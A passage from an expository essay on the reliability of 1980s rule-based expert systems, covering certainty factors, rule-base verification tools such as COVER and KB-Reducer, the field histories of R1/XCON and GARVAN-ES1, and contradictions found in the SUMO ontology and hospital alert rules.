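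- If the first ball is black, the probability of Urn 1 was one third and remains one third. The black ball rules out Urn 2, but it favours Urn 3 over Urn 1 by just enough to cancel the gain. The correct factor is 0.
- If a white ball came first, it ruled out Urn 3. A black ball now rules out Urn 2 as well and proves that it is Urn 1. The correct factor is 1.

No single number is right in both cases. Heckerman and Horvitz show that the assumption holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Here, "not Urn 1" is a mixture of Urn 2 and Urn 3, and each draw changes the mixture. They cite a proof that the same problem arises whenever more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses cover all the possibilities, as when a doctor is choosing between several infections.

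Another of their examples shows how adding a rule can change the correct certainty factor for an old one. A man named Holmes hears that his burglar alarm is ringing, and an expert has given a high factor to the rule "If the alarm rings, then there is a burglary". Someone then extends the rule base to cover earthquakes, which also set off the alarm. If the radio now reports an earthquake, the ringing is much weaker evidence of a burglary, so the old factor is too high. The expert would have to lower it for that case, but a certainty factor can't depend on such a condition.

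How much this matters in practice is less clear. According to Heckerman and Horvitz, MYCIN's creators accepted that many of its rules lacked semantic modularity. Yet Rushby reports that when MYCIN's developers varied the certainty factors, the results changed little. Errors in these numbers may therefore often be harmless, at least in MYCIN. The finding is less reassuring for cases like the urns, where the right number varies from 0 to 1 and any fixed value is sometimes badly wrong.

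Heckerman and Horvitz recommend influence diagrams, which are close relatives of Bayesian networks. An arrow from one statement to another means the first may affect the probability of the second. In Holmes's case, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and the diagram holds a probability of the alarm ringing for each of the four combinations of burglary and earthquake. When Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that the neighbour who phoned him may be joking, he adds a statement with a single arrow to "phone call" and has to reassess only the probabilities for the phone call.

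People still can't add knowledge freely under this method, but they can see which probabilities an addition affects. The number of probabilities grows quickly, though. A yes-or-no statement with arrows from ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values, unless the designers can calculate some of them from simpler ones.

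## Can a program find the conflicts and gaps in a rule base?

Faults in a large rule base are hard to find by reading, and test cases often miss them too. The builders of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on experimental treatments, found that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that examines the rules themselves, even before the expert system can run. Researchers built several more powerful checkers over the next decade.

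### A table of every combination

Each ONCOCIN rule sets one quantity, such as the dose of a drug within a particular course of chemotherapy. The checker collects the rules that set the same quantity in the same context. It then lists every combination of the values in their conditions and works out which rules apply to each.

Suwa and colleagues give the example of seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan. The rules refer to three yes-or-no conditions, so the table has eight rows:

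| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of treatment? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that apply | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80 (default: 76) | |
| No | Yes | No | (default: 76) | |
| No | No | Yes | 82 (default: 76) | |
| No | No | No | (default: 76) | |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667, same dose | Redundant |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 69 and 600, different doses | Conflict |
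| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 is a default that the engine tries only when no ordinary rule applies, so it doesn't conflict with Rules 80 and 82. Rules 69 and 600 conflict because Rule 600 gives the previous dose or 250 milligrams per square metre, whichever is less, while Rule 69 also reduces the dose for the blood counts. For each missing rule, the program writes the conditions in English and leaves the conclusion blank for a doctor to fill in.

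While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, which usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues don't say how many errors of each kind there were.

Some of the "missing" rules concern cases that cannot arise. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the same work, mentions pregnant men and alcoholic infants. Reports of such cases can still be useful. One meaningless combination led the team to realise that several yes-or-no quantities were different values of a single quantity.

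The method's main drawback is the size of its table. With p quantities that can each take m values, the table has mᵖ rows. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes a rule base of only 144 rules whose 49 quantities, with three values each, would need about 2.4 × 10²³ rows. The method worked for ONCOCIN because the contexts divided its rules into small groups. Many rule bases don't divide so well. In two that Preece and colleagues had available, more than 90% of the rules set the same quantity and would have gone into one table.

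### Comparing rules and conditions

Comparing rules two at a time takes much less computation. A rule base of 570 rules has 162,165 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes a program called CHECK that did this for expert systems at the aerospace company Lockheed.

CHECK compares the conditions of each pair of rules, then their conclusions, and then the conclusion of each rule with the conditions of the other. The last comparison produces a map of which rules can trigger which. A loop in the map means that some rules are circular, so a conclusion may depend on itself. CHECK also looks for conditions that nothing can satisfy and for dead-end conclusions, which often result from spelling mistakes. For example, if a rule concludes that someone is a "profesor", no rule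 about professors will use that conclusion.

However, according to Preece and colleagues, CHECK reports a conflict only if two rules have the same conditions and opposite conclusions. It would miss the conflict between the general braking rule and the icy-road rule, because the icy-road rule has an extra condition. Nguyen and colleagues state that CHECK had analysed a wide variety of rule bases, but Preece and colleagues found no examples from real rule bases in the published papers.

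Rushby's 1988 report describes a more general test by Bellman and Walter, whose rules were the basis of the gas-warning example. For each conclusion, the tester joins the conditions of all the rules that lead to it with "or". If two conclusions are incompatible, the tester checks whether their joined conditions can both be true. This test finds the braking conflict, because a collision can be imminent while the road is icy. It also handles numbers without listing every value. To find a gap, the tester can check whether the conditions of all the rules can be false at the same time. The gas-warning rules have a gap when the sensor is uncalibrated and the reading is exactly 6.

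This test is reliable only if the conditions are inputs. In the blood-thinner example, the conditions of the Give and Withhold rules are conclusions of other rules, so a checker has to trace each chain of rules back to facts about the patient.

### Following the chains

Ginsberg's method of knowledge-base reduction, which he developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gives each conclusion a "label" that lists the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. It begins with the rules that depend only on inputs and works upwards:

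1. The label for "risk of clots" is "bedridden, or major surgery".
2. The label for "risk of bleeding" is "major surgery, or stomach ulcer".
3. "Give a blood thinner" follows from the risk of clots, so it has the label "bedridden, or major surgery".
4. "Do not give a blood thinner" follows from the risk of bleeding, so it has the label "major surgery, or stomach ulcer".

The program, KB-Reducer, then compares the labels of incompatible conclusions. Major surgery is in both labels, so the program reports a contradiction. It also reports a potential contradiction for a bedridden patient with an ulcer, unless someone has declared that the two conditions can't occur together. Five of the eight combinations produce contradictory advice, and these two reports cover all five.

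Labels can grow quickly because, if a rule has two conditions, the program has to combine every set of inputs for one condition with every set for the other. KB-Reducer took ten hours of processor time on a workstation to check 570 rules, and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, considers this acceptable because nobody has to be present while the program runs. After a change to the rule base, the program should only need to redo the labels that the change affects.

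EVA, another Lockheed project, works backwards. A user declares that certain statements are incompatible, and a theorem prover tries to prove them all, assuming any inputs it needs. If it succeeds, those inputs are an example of a conflict. Without a declaration, EVA can find that the rules make someone both "male" and "not male", but it won't report someone who is both male and pregnant. EVA can also remove a rule and try to prove it from the others, which shows whether the rule is redundant. Lockheed had ambitious plans for EVA, but Preece reports that by the time of his survey the company had stopped developing it and nobody was using it.

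COVER, which Preece and colleagues developed at Concordia University in Montreal, checks a rule base at three levels. The quickest check looks for broken connections, such as inputs that no rule uses or conditions that nothing can satisfy. The next compares pairs of rules, and the slowest follows whole chains of rules. Users can run the quick check after every few changes and correct what it finds, since one faulty pair of rules can otherwise produce a long list of faulty chains.

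KB-Reducer doesn't look for gaps, but COVER does, and it uses two shortcuts to avoid a complete table:

- It combines only those inputs that the existing rules already relate to each other.
- It tries small combinations before large ones. If "does not teach" on its own leads to no conclusion about a member of a university, COVER reports that case once and skips the larger combinations that contain it.

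For the rule base with 49 quantities, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations instead of 2.4 × 10²³. But the first shortcut makes the check less thorough. If whoever wrote the medical rules never thought to connect ulcers with a patient's age, COVER may not report a missing rule for elderly patients with ulcers. A checker is therefore least likely to find a gap when the person who wrote the rules overlooked the whole subject.

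### Why a complete check is hard

No known method can check every rule base for conflicts in a reasonable time, even if the rules are simple. A program that could do this would also solve satisfiability, because any set of clauses can become a rule base:

1. For each variable, such as x, create two possible inputs, "x is true" and "x is false". A legal input contains exactly one of the two for every variable.
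2. For each statement in each clause, add a rule. The clause "x or not y", if it is Clause 2, produces "If x is true, then Clause 2 holds" and "If y is false, then Clause 2 holds".
3. Add the rule "If all the clauses hold, then D".
4. Add a rule without conditions that always concludes "not D".

A conflict is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If a user enters an assignment of values that satisfies the formula, the rules derive that every clause holds and therefore D, which conflicts with "not D". Conversely, if some legal input causes a conflict, the engine must have derived D, so every clause holds and the input satisfies the formula.

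The four clauses used earlier to explain SAT solvers were "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". They produce ten rules. Each of the four legal inputs violates one clause, so the rules never conflict. If we delete the last clause and adjust the rules to match, the input "x is true, y is true" satisfies the other three clauses and causes a conflict.

These are all Horn rules, so the engine can process any single input in time proportional to the rules' total length. But the checker must cover 2ⁿ legal inputs for n variables. If every combination of input facts were legal, the checker would only need to enter all the facts at once and look for incompatible conclusions, because new facts never remove old conclusions under Horn rules. Declarations that rule out impossible cases, such as pregnant men, reduce false alarms but make the check hard.

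Gaps are hard to find even when there are no chains. A satisfiability formula can be turned into a rule base with one rule for each clause. Each rule gives an answer when every part of its clause is false, so "x or y" becomes "If x is false and y is false, then the answer is yes". An input gets no answer exactly when it satisfies every clause, so the rule base has a gap exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Unless someone finds a fast method for satisfiability, no check that is always fast and misses nothing can replace ONCOCIN's table.

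KB-Reducer may have to generate up to 3ⁿ sets for n inputs, because each input can be present, absent or irrelevant. Ginsberg expected this to be rare, since a designer would have to write rules that distinguish between that many cases. Chains of rules weaken his argument. Given twenty clauses, each with three variables that appear nowhere else, the construction above produces only 62 rules, but the label for D contains 3²⁰ sets of inputs, or about 3.5 billion, because any choice of one statement from each clause is enough to derive D. A SAT solver could find one of these sets almost immediately. Finding one conflict therefore takes far less computation in this case than listing them all, and a designer who corrects conflicts one at a time may not need the full list.

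If the rules use full first-order logic, no program can completely check every rule base, however long it runs.

If a complete check finds no conflict and the declarations about possible inputs are right, no legal input can cause one, including inputs nobody has tested. No practical amount of testing could establish this for a large rule base.

### What the checkers found in real systems

The most detailed evidence comes from *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, in which Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems. Three were in operational use, one diagnosing faults for Bell Canada, one selecting products for the manufacturer 3M and one planning patients' care for Britain's health service. The other two were demonstrations, one for neurological diagnosis and one for NASA. Developers had finished and tested all five systems and delivered them to their users.

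COVER still found anomalies, sometimes a surprisingly large number, and many were real errors. For example, in DISPLAN, the health service's planning system, one rule set "going home" to "no" for a homeless patient. Another rule set every category in the home assessment, including "going home", to "irrelevant" for the same kind of patient. The second rule doesn't mention going home by name, so a reader could easily miss the conflict.

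DISPLAN also contained a redundant rule, which showed that someone had left a change unfinished. The rule stated that lucid patients have no problem with their mental state. The developers later introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment. One new rule made the assessment of mental state irrelevant for lucid patients, and another stated that there is no problem in any irrelevant category. Together these made the old rule unnecessary. It did no harm yet, but anyone who later changed the new rules might not have realised that the old one was still in force.

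The full check was practical on all five systems, taking hours for Bell Canada's and minutes or seconds for the others. The time depended mainly on how many conditions the rules had and how long the chains were, and the number of rules did not predict it. Most chains were short. According to Preece, Boeing had a similar experience with a later version of KB-Reducer, which found a variety of faults in seven systems and never ran into the worst case, although it took a lot of computation to run.

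Preece and Shinghal concluded that the quickest checks were the most useful, because they found many anomalies and these were usually errors. They also noted that many popular commercial tools for building expert systems lacked such checks. If errors this simple survived testing and delivery, then part of the trouble with 1980s rule bases was careless mistakes that a quick check could have caught.

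These results come from the developers of COVER, who acknowledge that their five systems are not a statistically significant sample. In a later review, *Building the Right System Right*, Preece called knowledge about how well such methods work "very restricted and sparse". The checkers also mostly left out rules with certainty factors like MYCIN's. Preece and colleagues excluded these rules because the meaning of the certainty factors was poorly defined.

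### A second look at the NASA system

Two teams independently examined the NASA demonstration, which diagnosed faults in an astronaut's jet-powered backpack. COVER found a rule that could never fire because it required the gyroscope to be on while the system that keeps the astronaut's orientation steady was off. The developers had written "off" where they meant "on". Rushby and Crow had already found the same mistake in four rules.

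Rushby and Crow list eleven problems, some of which a simple checker can detect. For example, four statements appear as conclusions but no rule uses them, and one rule adds "checking thruster" to working memory instead of "checking thrusters".

Other problems were more dangerous and harder to detect by comparing rules. The system assumed that exactly one of three sources was sending a command: the hand control for movement, the hand control for rotation or the gyroscope. If none was, the program looped endlessly. If more than one was, it reported that the backpack was working correctly without having run any tests, so a critical fault could go undetected. That report looks like a normal answer, and only someone who knows what the tests are for would recognise it as an error.

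Certain changes to the order of the rules also made the program fail completely. It worked only because the engine happened to keep the rules in their original order, although the engine's documentation warned that this order was not guaranteed. COVER analyses rules as logical statements, whose order makes no difference, so it cannot detect this kind of fault.

Rushby and Crow reproduced what the system did in 100 lines of BASIC, whereas the rule-based version took 1,500. They admit that the task was poorly suited to rules because it is mostly a fixed sequence of steps. Their results are therefore better evidence about the misuse of rule-based languages than about systems that contain real expert knowledge.

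### Anomalies that are not errors

Many anomalies that a checker reports are harmless. Preece and Shinghal found that three kinds were the least likely to be errors: a specific rule alongside a more general one, circular rules that the designers intended, and missing rules for cases where the system should do nothing.

Bell Canada's system had two rules for faults that light warning lamps. One applied when four particular lamps were on, and the other required only the first three. The rules recommended different replacement cards. COVER reported the more specific rule as redundant because both rules reach the same formal conclusion and the card recommendations are a side effect. In use, however, the engine took the first matching rule, and the designers had put the more specific one first. They could have removed the dependence on order by adding "and the fourth lamp is off" to the general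 rule, but they chose not to because this would have made the rules more complicated.

COVER also reported a missing rule for a case in which a fuse had not blown and the user had replaced it. This case needs no rule, because the system asks about replacing the fuse only if it has blown.

A checker's reports therefore depend on its assumptions about the engine. KB-Reducer assumes that every rule whose conditions hold will fire and that no conclusion is ever withdrawn. If the real engine picks one rule and ignores the others, a conflict that KB-Reducer reports may never appear in the output, but the order of the rules may then determine which of the two answers the engine gives.

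The tools defined faults differently. CHECK counted a rule as redundant only if it duplicated another, whereas KB-Reducer counted any rule that the rest of the rule base made unnecessary. Preece and Shinghal reject Rushby's view that the theory behind such tests was poorly understood, and argue that the early tools' definitions are straightforward to restate in logic. Both views are partly right. Preece and colleagues did produce exact definitions, but only after the early tools had been in circulation for years. A clean report from one of those tools still covers only the faults it was designed to find.

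### Consistent, complete and false

A rule base can pass every one of these checks and still be dangerous. Suppose a hospital replaces its four rules about blood thinners with one:

> Give every patient a blood thinner.

This rule base has no conflicts or gaps, because every patient gets exactly one answer. It would still give a blood thinner to someone with a bleeding ulcer. A checker compares rules with each other and with the user's declarations, but as Preece points out, it has no access to knowledge about the real world.

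The declarations can also be false. If someone wrongly declares that no bedridden patient has an ulcer, KB-Reducer will stop reporting the potential contradiction, but the expert system will still give contradictory advice for bedridden patients who do have ulcers.

Repairs carry a similar risk. When ONCOCIN's checker proposes a rule with a blank conclusion, any dose a doctor enters will close the gap. The next run of the checker will then report nothing for that row of the table, even if the dose is wrong.

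## What did the expert systems of the 1980s show in use?

COVER found errors in expert systems that their developers had already tested and delivered. Many of these errors came from the way people built rule bases. Two well-documented systems show how hard it was to correct such errors once customers depended on the results.

### Getting rules out of experts

To build an expert system, a programmer known as a knowledge engineer usually began by asking an expert how to handle typical cases. The engineer wrote the answers as rules and ran the program. The expert reviewed the results and objected to the bad ones, and the engineer added or changed rules until the objections stopped.

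John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes the development of R1, a program he built at Carnegie Mellon University for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX-11/780 computer with about 400 possible components, and most orders were one of a kind. R1 had to add any missing parts to an order and work out where everything should go. McDermott learned the basics from a Digital engineer and two manuals, and by April 1979 he had a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He guessed that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed.

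Over the next five months, Digital's experts reviewed R1's output. Discussing a mistake usually produced several rules, one to correct it and others for related situations the expert now remembered. By the end of September R1 had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic task.

The experts couldn't tell in advance what they had left out. They swore they had explained everything about two parts of the task, so McDermott wrote those parts as fixed procedures, but the experts were mistaken. Rushby cites psychological evidence, reported by Cooke and McDonald, that people often cannot accurately describe how they think. The intended format also affects what an engineer collects, so an engineer who needs if-then rules will come away with them even if the expert doesn't decide that way.

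R1's rules were certainly incomplete, which supports part of Parnas's judgement that rules obtained by studying people are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". It is harder to tell whether they were also inconsistent, because R1 relied heavily on an engine that applied the more specific of two competing rules, which can hide a conflict.

A study by Dawes and Corrigan, which Rushby describes, provides better evidence of inaccuracy. Expert judges predicted students' grades at the University of Oregon, and the average correlation between their predictions and the actual grades was 0.37. A simple formula fitted to the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.43, presumably because it applied their reasoning more consistently than they did. A formula that gave every piece of information equal weight had a correlation of 0.60. A rule base that copied these judges perfectly would have copied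 their mistakes too. Such formulas do well only on certain kinds of judgement, so the result does not extend to every expert.

### Programs without specifications

Parnas also criticised the habit of adding a rule whenever someone found a case that the existing rules didn't handle. He thought this usually produced a program that people understood poorly and could not easily predict.

Rushby lists four sources of unreliability in expert systems. Developers tinkered with the systems without a clear statement of what the systems should do. The systems depended on knowledge that people struggled to put into words. Their inference engines had to choose between competing rules, so a small change in the input could produce a very different output. The engines also used unsound shortcuts, such as omitting the occurs check in Prolog.

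Tinkering makes the other problems harder to detect, because without a specification nobody can say for certain whether an output is a failure. Rushby points out that almost any answer may look reasonable at the time. A wrong diagnosis might be discovered only when a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic takes the engine apart.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe a style called "exploratory programming", in which developers work out the specification and the program together. They thought it appropriate where efficiency was the main concern and the knowledge base was small and seldom changed. Many expert systems grew or kept changing, but their developers rarely went back to write a specification. Rushby quotes Green and Keyes on the resulting vicious circle, in which customers didn't require verification and validation because nobody knew how to do them,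 and nobody learned how because customers didn't require them.

### Ten cases and fifty orders

Rushby counted only ten formal test cases in MYCIN's evaluation and fifty in R1's. One reason the numbers were so small is that evaluations took so much of the experts' time. In an early evaluation of MYCIN, the experts took a year to return all their booklets.

In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a trial of MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections. Eight specialists judged its recommendations for ten cases alongside those of nine people, ranging from students to faculty members, without knowing which came from the program. MYCIN received 52 of a possible 80 approvals (65%), and the best-scoring person received 50 (62.5%). Such a small difference suggests that MYCIN equalled the best physicians rather than beat them.

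This is good evidence of competence, but a hospital that wanted assurance would also need to know how often MYCIN recommends something dangerous. A program that makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of four still has about a 6% chance of getting through ten randomly chosen cases without one. With fifty cases, a program that makes such a mistake in one case out of 17 has about a 5% chance of making none. Both tests are far too small to support a claim such as one dangerous mistake in a million cases.

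Rushby observed that such tests seemed intended to show that a system could work well, not to find out how often it worked badly. He proposed separate requirements for how well a system should perform and how badly it may perform. For example, the research institute SRI had an expert system that planned how to load army equipment onto aircraft. The best loading plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. But every plan must keep the aircraft balanced while the crew moves heavy equipment and drops it by parachute, and a separate program can check this.

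### R1 in the factory

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979. It had planned to use sets of 50 orders until R1 did well enough, but it reduced each set to ten and stopped after five sets. Six experts checked the results, according to McDermott (Rushby says twelve). R1 made 12 mistakes in the 50 orders, nearly all in details finer than those Digital's staff normally worked out. The experts were impressed, and Digital put R1 into regular use, expecting that it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

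Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of components, incorrect rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person who filed the report. Incorrect or missing rules were therefore at fault in about two-fifths of the reports, or roughly 16% of all orders.

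The test had given little warning of this. Digital had tested R1 on the latest orders it received. Rushby notes that many were trivial and that nobody had looked for difficult ones. The experts also disagreed about the right way to configure some systems. McDermott later admitted that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

Another problem came from a requirement rather than from incorrect rules about computers. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 added the missing parts to incomplete orders, about a fifth of the total. McDermott was shocked, because adding them was one of the main reasons for developing R1. Factory staff assembled what they could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't use a plan that included parts nobody had ordered. R1 did what its developers intended, but they had not validated the requirement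 with the people who assembled the computers.

By then, McDermott's team had also rewritten R1 in a newer version of its rule language. The new program had only about 500 rules but did more than the old one. The team eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying the way R1 worked. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base convoluted, even if there is no other practical way to collect it.

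New abilities and corrections brought R1 back up to about 850 rules by December. McDermott reports that two major additions, which let R1 handle incomplete orders and customers' special requirements, needed almost no changes to the existing rules. This supports the claim that people can extend rule bases easily, at least for a system of that size whose original developer is still available.

R1, later known as XCON, still performed satisfactorily as it grew, but it became harder and harder to modify. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. Wright (1993) considers the effort of keeping the rules "up-to-date, consistent, and valid" XCON's most serious drawback. Digital estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, so a correct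 rule could soon become false.

Digital responded by developing a more structured rule language called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). XCON's developers had left much of its sequence of steps implicit in the conditions of its rules, as the developers of NASA's backpack system also did. In RIME, developers had to state which part of the task a rule belonged to and what it did there, so that someone making a change could find the other rules it might affect.

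Despite these difficulties, XCON was a commercial success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. If that accuracy applied to all 80,000 orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 were wrong. Digital could tolerate these errors because a wrong order usually meant a delay or a missing cable, but the same failure rate would make a braking system useless.

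### Twice the rules for a few more correct reports

GARVAN-ES1 also kept growing, even though it did not have to keep up with new products. From 1984 it wrote comments on thyroid blood tests for a laboratory at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, to help doctors interpret the results. According to *Maintaining an Expert System* (1989), by Paul Compton and colleagues, experts accepted about 96% of its reports when it first went into routine use. Raising the figure to 99.7% took several years of corrections, during which the rule base roughly doubled.

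The gain was less than four percentage points, but it reduced the error rate from one report in 25 to about one in 300, which matters to patients. To reach one error in a million, the developers would have had to reduce the rate by another factor of 3,000. The remaining errors are also rarer than the corrected ones, so each takes longer to appear and correcting it improves fewer reports.

Changing a rule to handle a new patient could also make it give the wrong answer for an earlier one. Compton's team therefore kept the cases that had led to changes and ran them again after each edit. Some rules accumulated so many conditions and exceptions that their original meaning was hard to recognise.

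Compton came to believe that experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the case and the alternatives they are considering. An expert asked why a patient has an overactive thyroid rather than a normal one mentions whatever separates those two diagnoses. That may answer the question well, but if an engineer turns it into a general rule, the rule will also apply to patients the expert wasn't thinking about.

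Compton and Bob Jansen developed "ripple-down rules" to preserve this context. Each correction becomes an exception attached to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the engine considers it only when that rule applies. In the braking example, an engineer would attach "unless the road is icy" to the rule about threatened collisions. A bad exception can't affect decisions that don't involve its rule, but it may still be wrong for other cases that reach the same rule.

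### Why expert systems declined

Bloomfield and Rushby name faulty interactions between rules as one reason expert systems died out. The best evidence on the question comes from Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), a telephone survey of systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill found that managerial problems, rather than failure to meet technical or economic goals, appeared to be the main reason so many systems were short-lived. Users did not accept the systems, developers left, companies had trouble moving from development to maintenance, and organisations changed their priorities. *Contrasting successful and unsuccessful Expert Systems*, which compares two very successful systems with two less successful ones, also emphasises demonstrable benefits, adequate resources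 and a commitment to put the system into use.

These findings count against the idea that most expert systems failed because conflicting rules gave wrong answers. However, some failures attributed to management may have partly been problems with rules. If a company lost the only person who understood how its rules interacted, it may have recorded the failure as a staffing problem, even though the system might have survived with a clearer rule base. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) discusses dependence between rules as a maintenance problem in a working system. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who worked with the industry, also lists debugging and maintaining rules among the technical reasons the industry failed. Owners may also have missed some wrong answers because many systems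 had no specification to check them against.

MYCIN did well in tests but never went into routine clinical use. Doctors would have had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions, and hospitals were unsure who would be responsible for a mistake.

Hardware and inflated expectations did further harm. Many early tools ran on expensive workstations built for the programming language Lisp, and the makers of these machines lost their market in the late 1980s as cheaper general-purpose computers improved. In Britain, the workstations never had much influence on business. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins quote one analyst's finding that British software for personal computers dominated that market, and their own survey supported it. Gill notes that forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size. Most researchers had also moved on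 by the end of the decade to methods that seemed to learn better and store knowledge more flexibly, according to *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems?* (Harmon, 2017).

It is less clear how far the use of expert systems declined. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for expert systems in real use and found few. But *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, and 97% of the papers it surveyed had appeared since 1986. Publications don't show how long a system lasted, so many of the 440 may have been used only briefly, like those in Gill's survey. But the publications do suggest that companies were still putting expert systems into use while the industry selling the tools was in trouble.

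Bloomfield and Rushby's "one reason" is therefore defensible if it refers mainly to the cost of maintenance. XCON's history shows that a large rule base can become expensive to keep consistent even when its answers are good. There is much less evidence that faulty answers drove customers away, and Gill's survey gives more weight to staff, users and company priorities.

### Where rule engines survived

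The companies that stayed in business looked for narrower tasks. KMWorld's *Getting answers to questions* describes expert systems as ideal for specific, well-understood problems, which include most routine decisions and queries inside companies. Banks and insurers still use rule engines to check applications and set prices, often under the name "business rules". Ripple-down rules also went into commercial use in pathology laboratories, where experts add rules as they review reports.

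Companies make many business rules themselves, so they don't need to extract that knowledge from experts. A rule that applicants must be at least 18 correctly states the company's policy because the company adopted it. Such rules can still conflict or leave gaps, but managers can settle most disputes by deciding what the policy should be. Doctors can't settle a dispute about a blood thinner that way, because the right answer depends on what the drug does to the patient.

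## Do today's symbolic systems, alone or joined to machine learning, avoid these problems?

People still build and extend large rule bases by hand. Two well-studied kinds are ontologies and hospital alert systems. An ontology is a set of definitions and rules about what kinds of things exist and how they are related. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) has about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written statements on subjects from sets to the weather. Theorem provers can draw conclusions from these statements.

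### Contradictions in large ontologies

Pease and Schulz write in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that they cannot prove that all of the SUMO ontology is consistent. A program could prove it by constructing an example that satisfies every rule, but SUMO is far too large for such programs. A theorem prover can search for a contradiction instead, but on the full ontology it usually runs out of time or memory.

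Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (2017), describe a way to search an ontology in pieces:

1. Choose a term from the ontology.
2. Collect axioms that contain it, then the axioms that define the other terms in those, and so on up to a limit.
3. Give the collection to a theorem prover for a few seconds. If the collection contradicts itself, so does the whole ontology.

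They ran 48,600 of these searches on a 2010 version of SUMO. People had believed this version was consistent until a competition for theorem provers exposed a contradiction. The searches found contradictions 653 times, and every one involved the same axiom, which was meant to define the union of two sets but had "instance" where it needed "member". With that axiom removed, they found no more contradictions. However, about 85% of the original searches had run out of time, so other contradictions may remain. The same method found two contradictions in part of another large ontology, OpenCyc.

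Schulz and colleagues also planted errors to see how many the method would find. They removed the assumption that something is not empty from more than 6,000 statements in Mizar, a library of formal mathematics in which weeks of earlier computation had found no contradiction. They ran a prover on 3,600 collections of statements, repaired the damaged statements it exposed, and repeated the process. One prover exposed 53 damaged statements and another 29 more. After these repairs, the collections still contained 3,188 damaged statements. A search that finds no contradiction is therefore weak evidence that the rules are right.

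Some contradictions are very hard to find. Pease and Schulz generated 45,387 collections of rules from a later version of SUMO and ran a prover on them for more than a day. The prover found a contradiction that took 120 steps to derive from rules about storms, regions and the United Nations. Under these rules, a cyclonic storm has an air stream, every air stream has something in it, and anything located in an air stream is a gas, but the United Nations is not a gas. Pease and Schulz traced the error to the word "located", since a bird can be in an air stream without being a gas, and changed the rule to cover only the parts of an air stream.

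The rule as printed has another fault, which would explain how the United Nations appeared in the proof. It calls the thing in the air stream "AIR" and the thing that is a gas "AR", so taken literally, it means that if anything is in an air stream, everything is a gas. The misspelling may be only in the paper. If SUMO contained it too, the repair would have removed the contradiction but not the misspelling.

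Contradictions like this one may do little harm in practice. Pease and Schulz find only a few each year, and report that SUMO has been useful and accurate even while some remained undiscovered. In classical logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, but a prover with limited time rarely reaches a contradiction that is 120 steps away. Pease and Schulz also recommend a simple check of whether a proof by contradiction uses the negated statement it started from. If it doesn't, the axioms contradict each other and the proof is worthless.

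This safeguard can miss a proof that uses both the negation and axioms that already contradict each other. Better provers also find contradictions that take more steps to derive, so upgrading the prover can expose a fault in axioms that nobody has changed.

### Hospital alerts that fail

A hospital's alert system warns a doctor when a patient's record matches a rule. In *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues describe a rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert stopped working after the drug's internal identifier changed in another computer system. The medical advice was still correct, but the rule no longer matched patients taking the drug.

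Doctors complain about false alarms, but they have little reason to notice an alert that never appears. As with the muddy radar, a fault looks the same as the absence of a problem. Wright, Hickman and colleagues also surveyed hospitals' chief medical information officers, and 93% of those who replied had experienced at least one malfunction. Officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.

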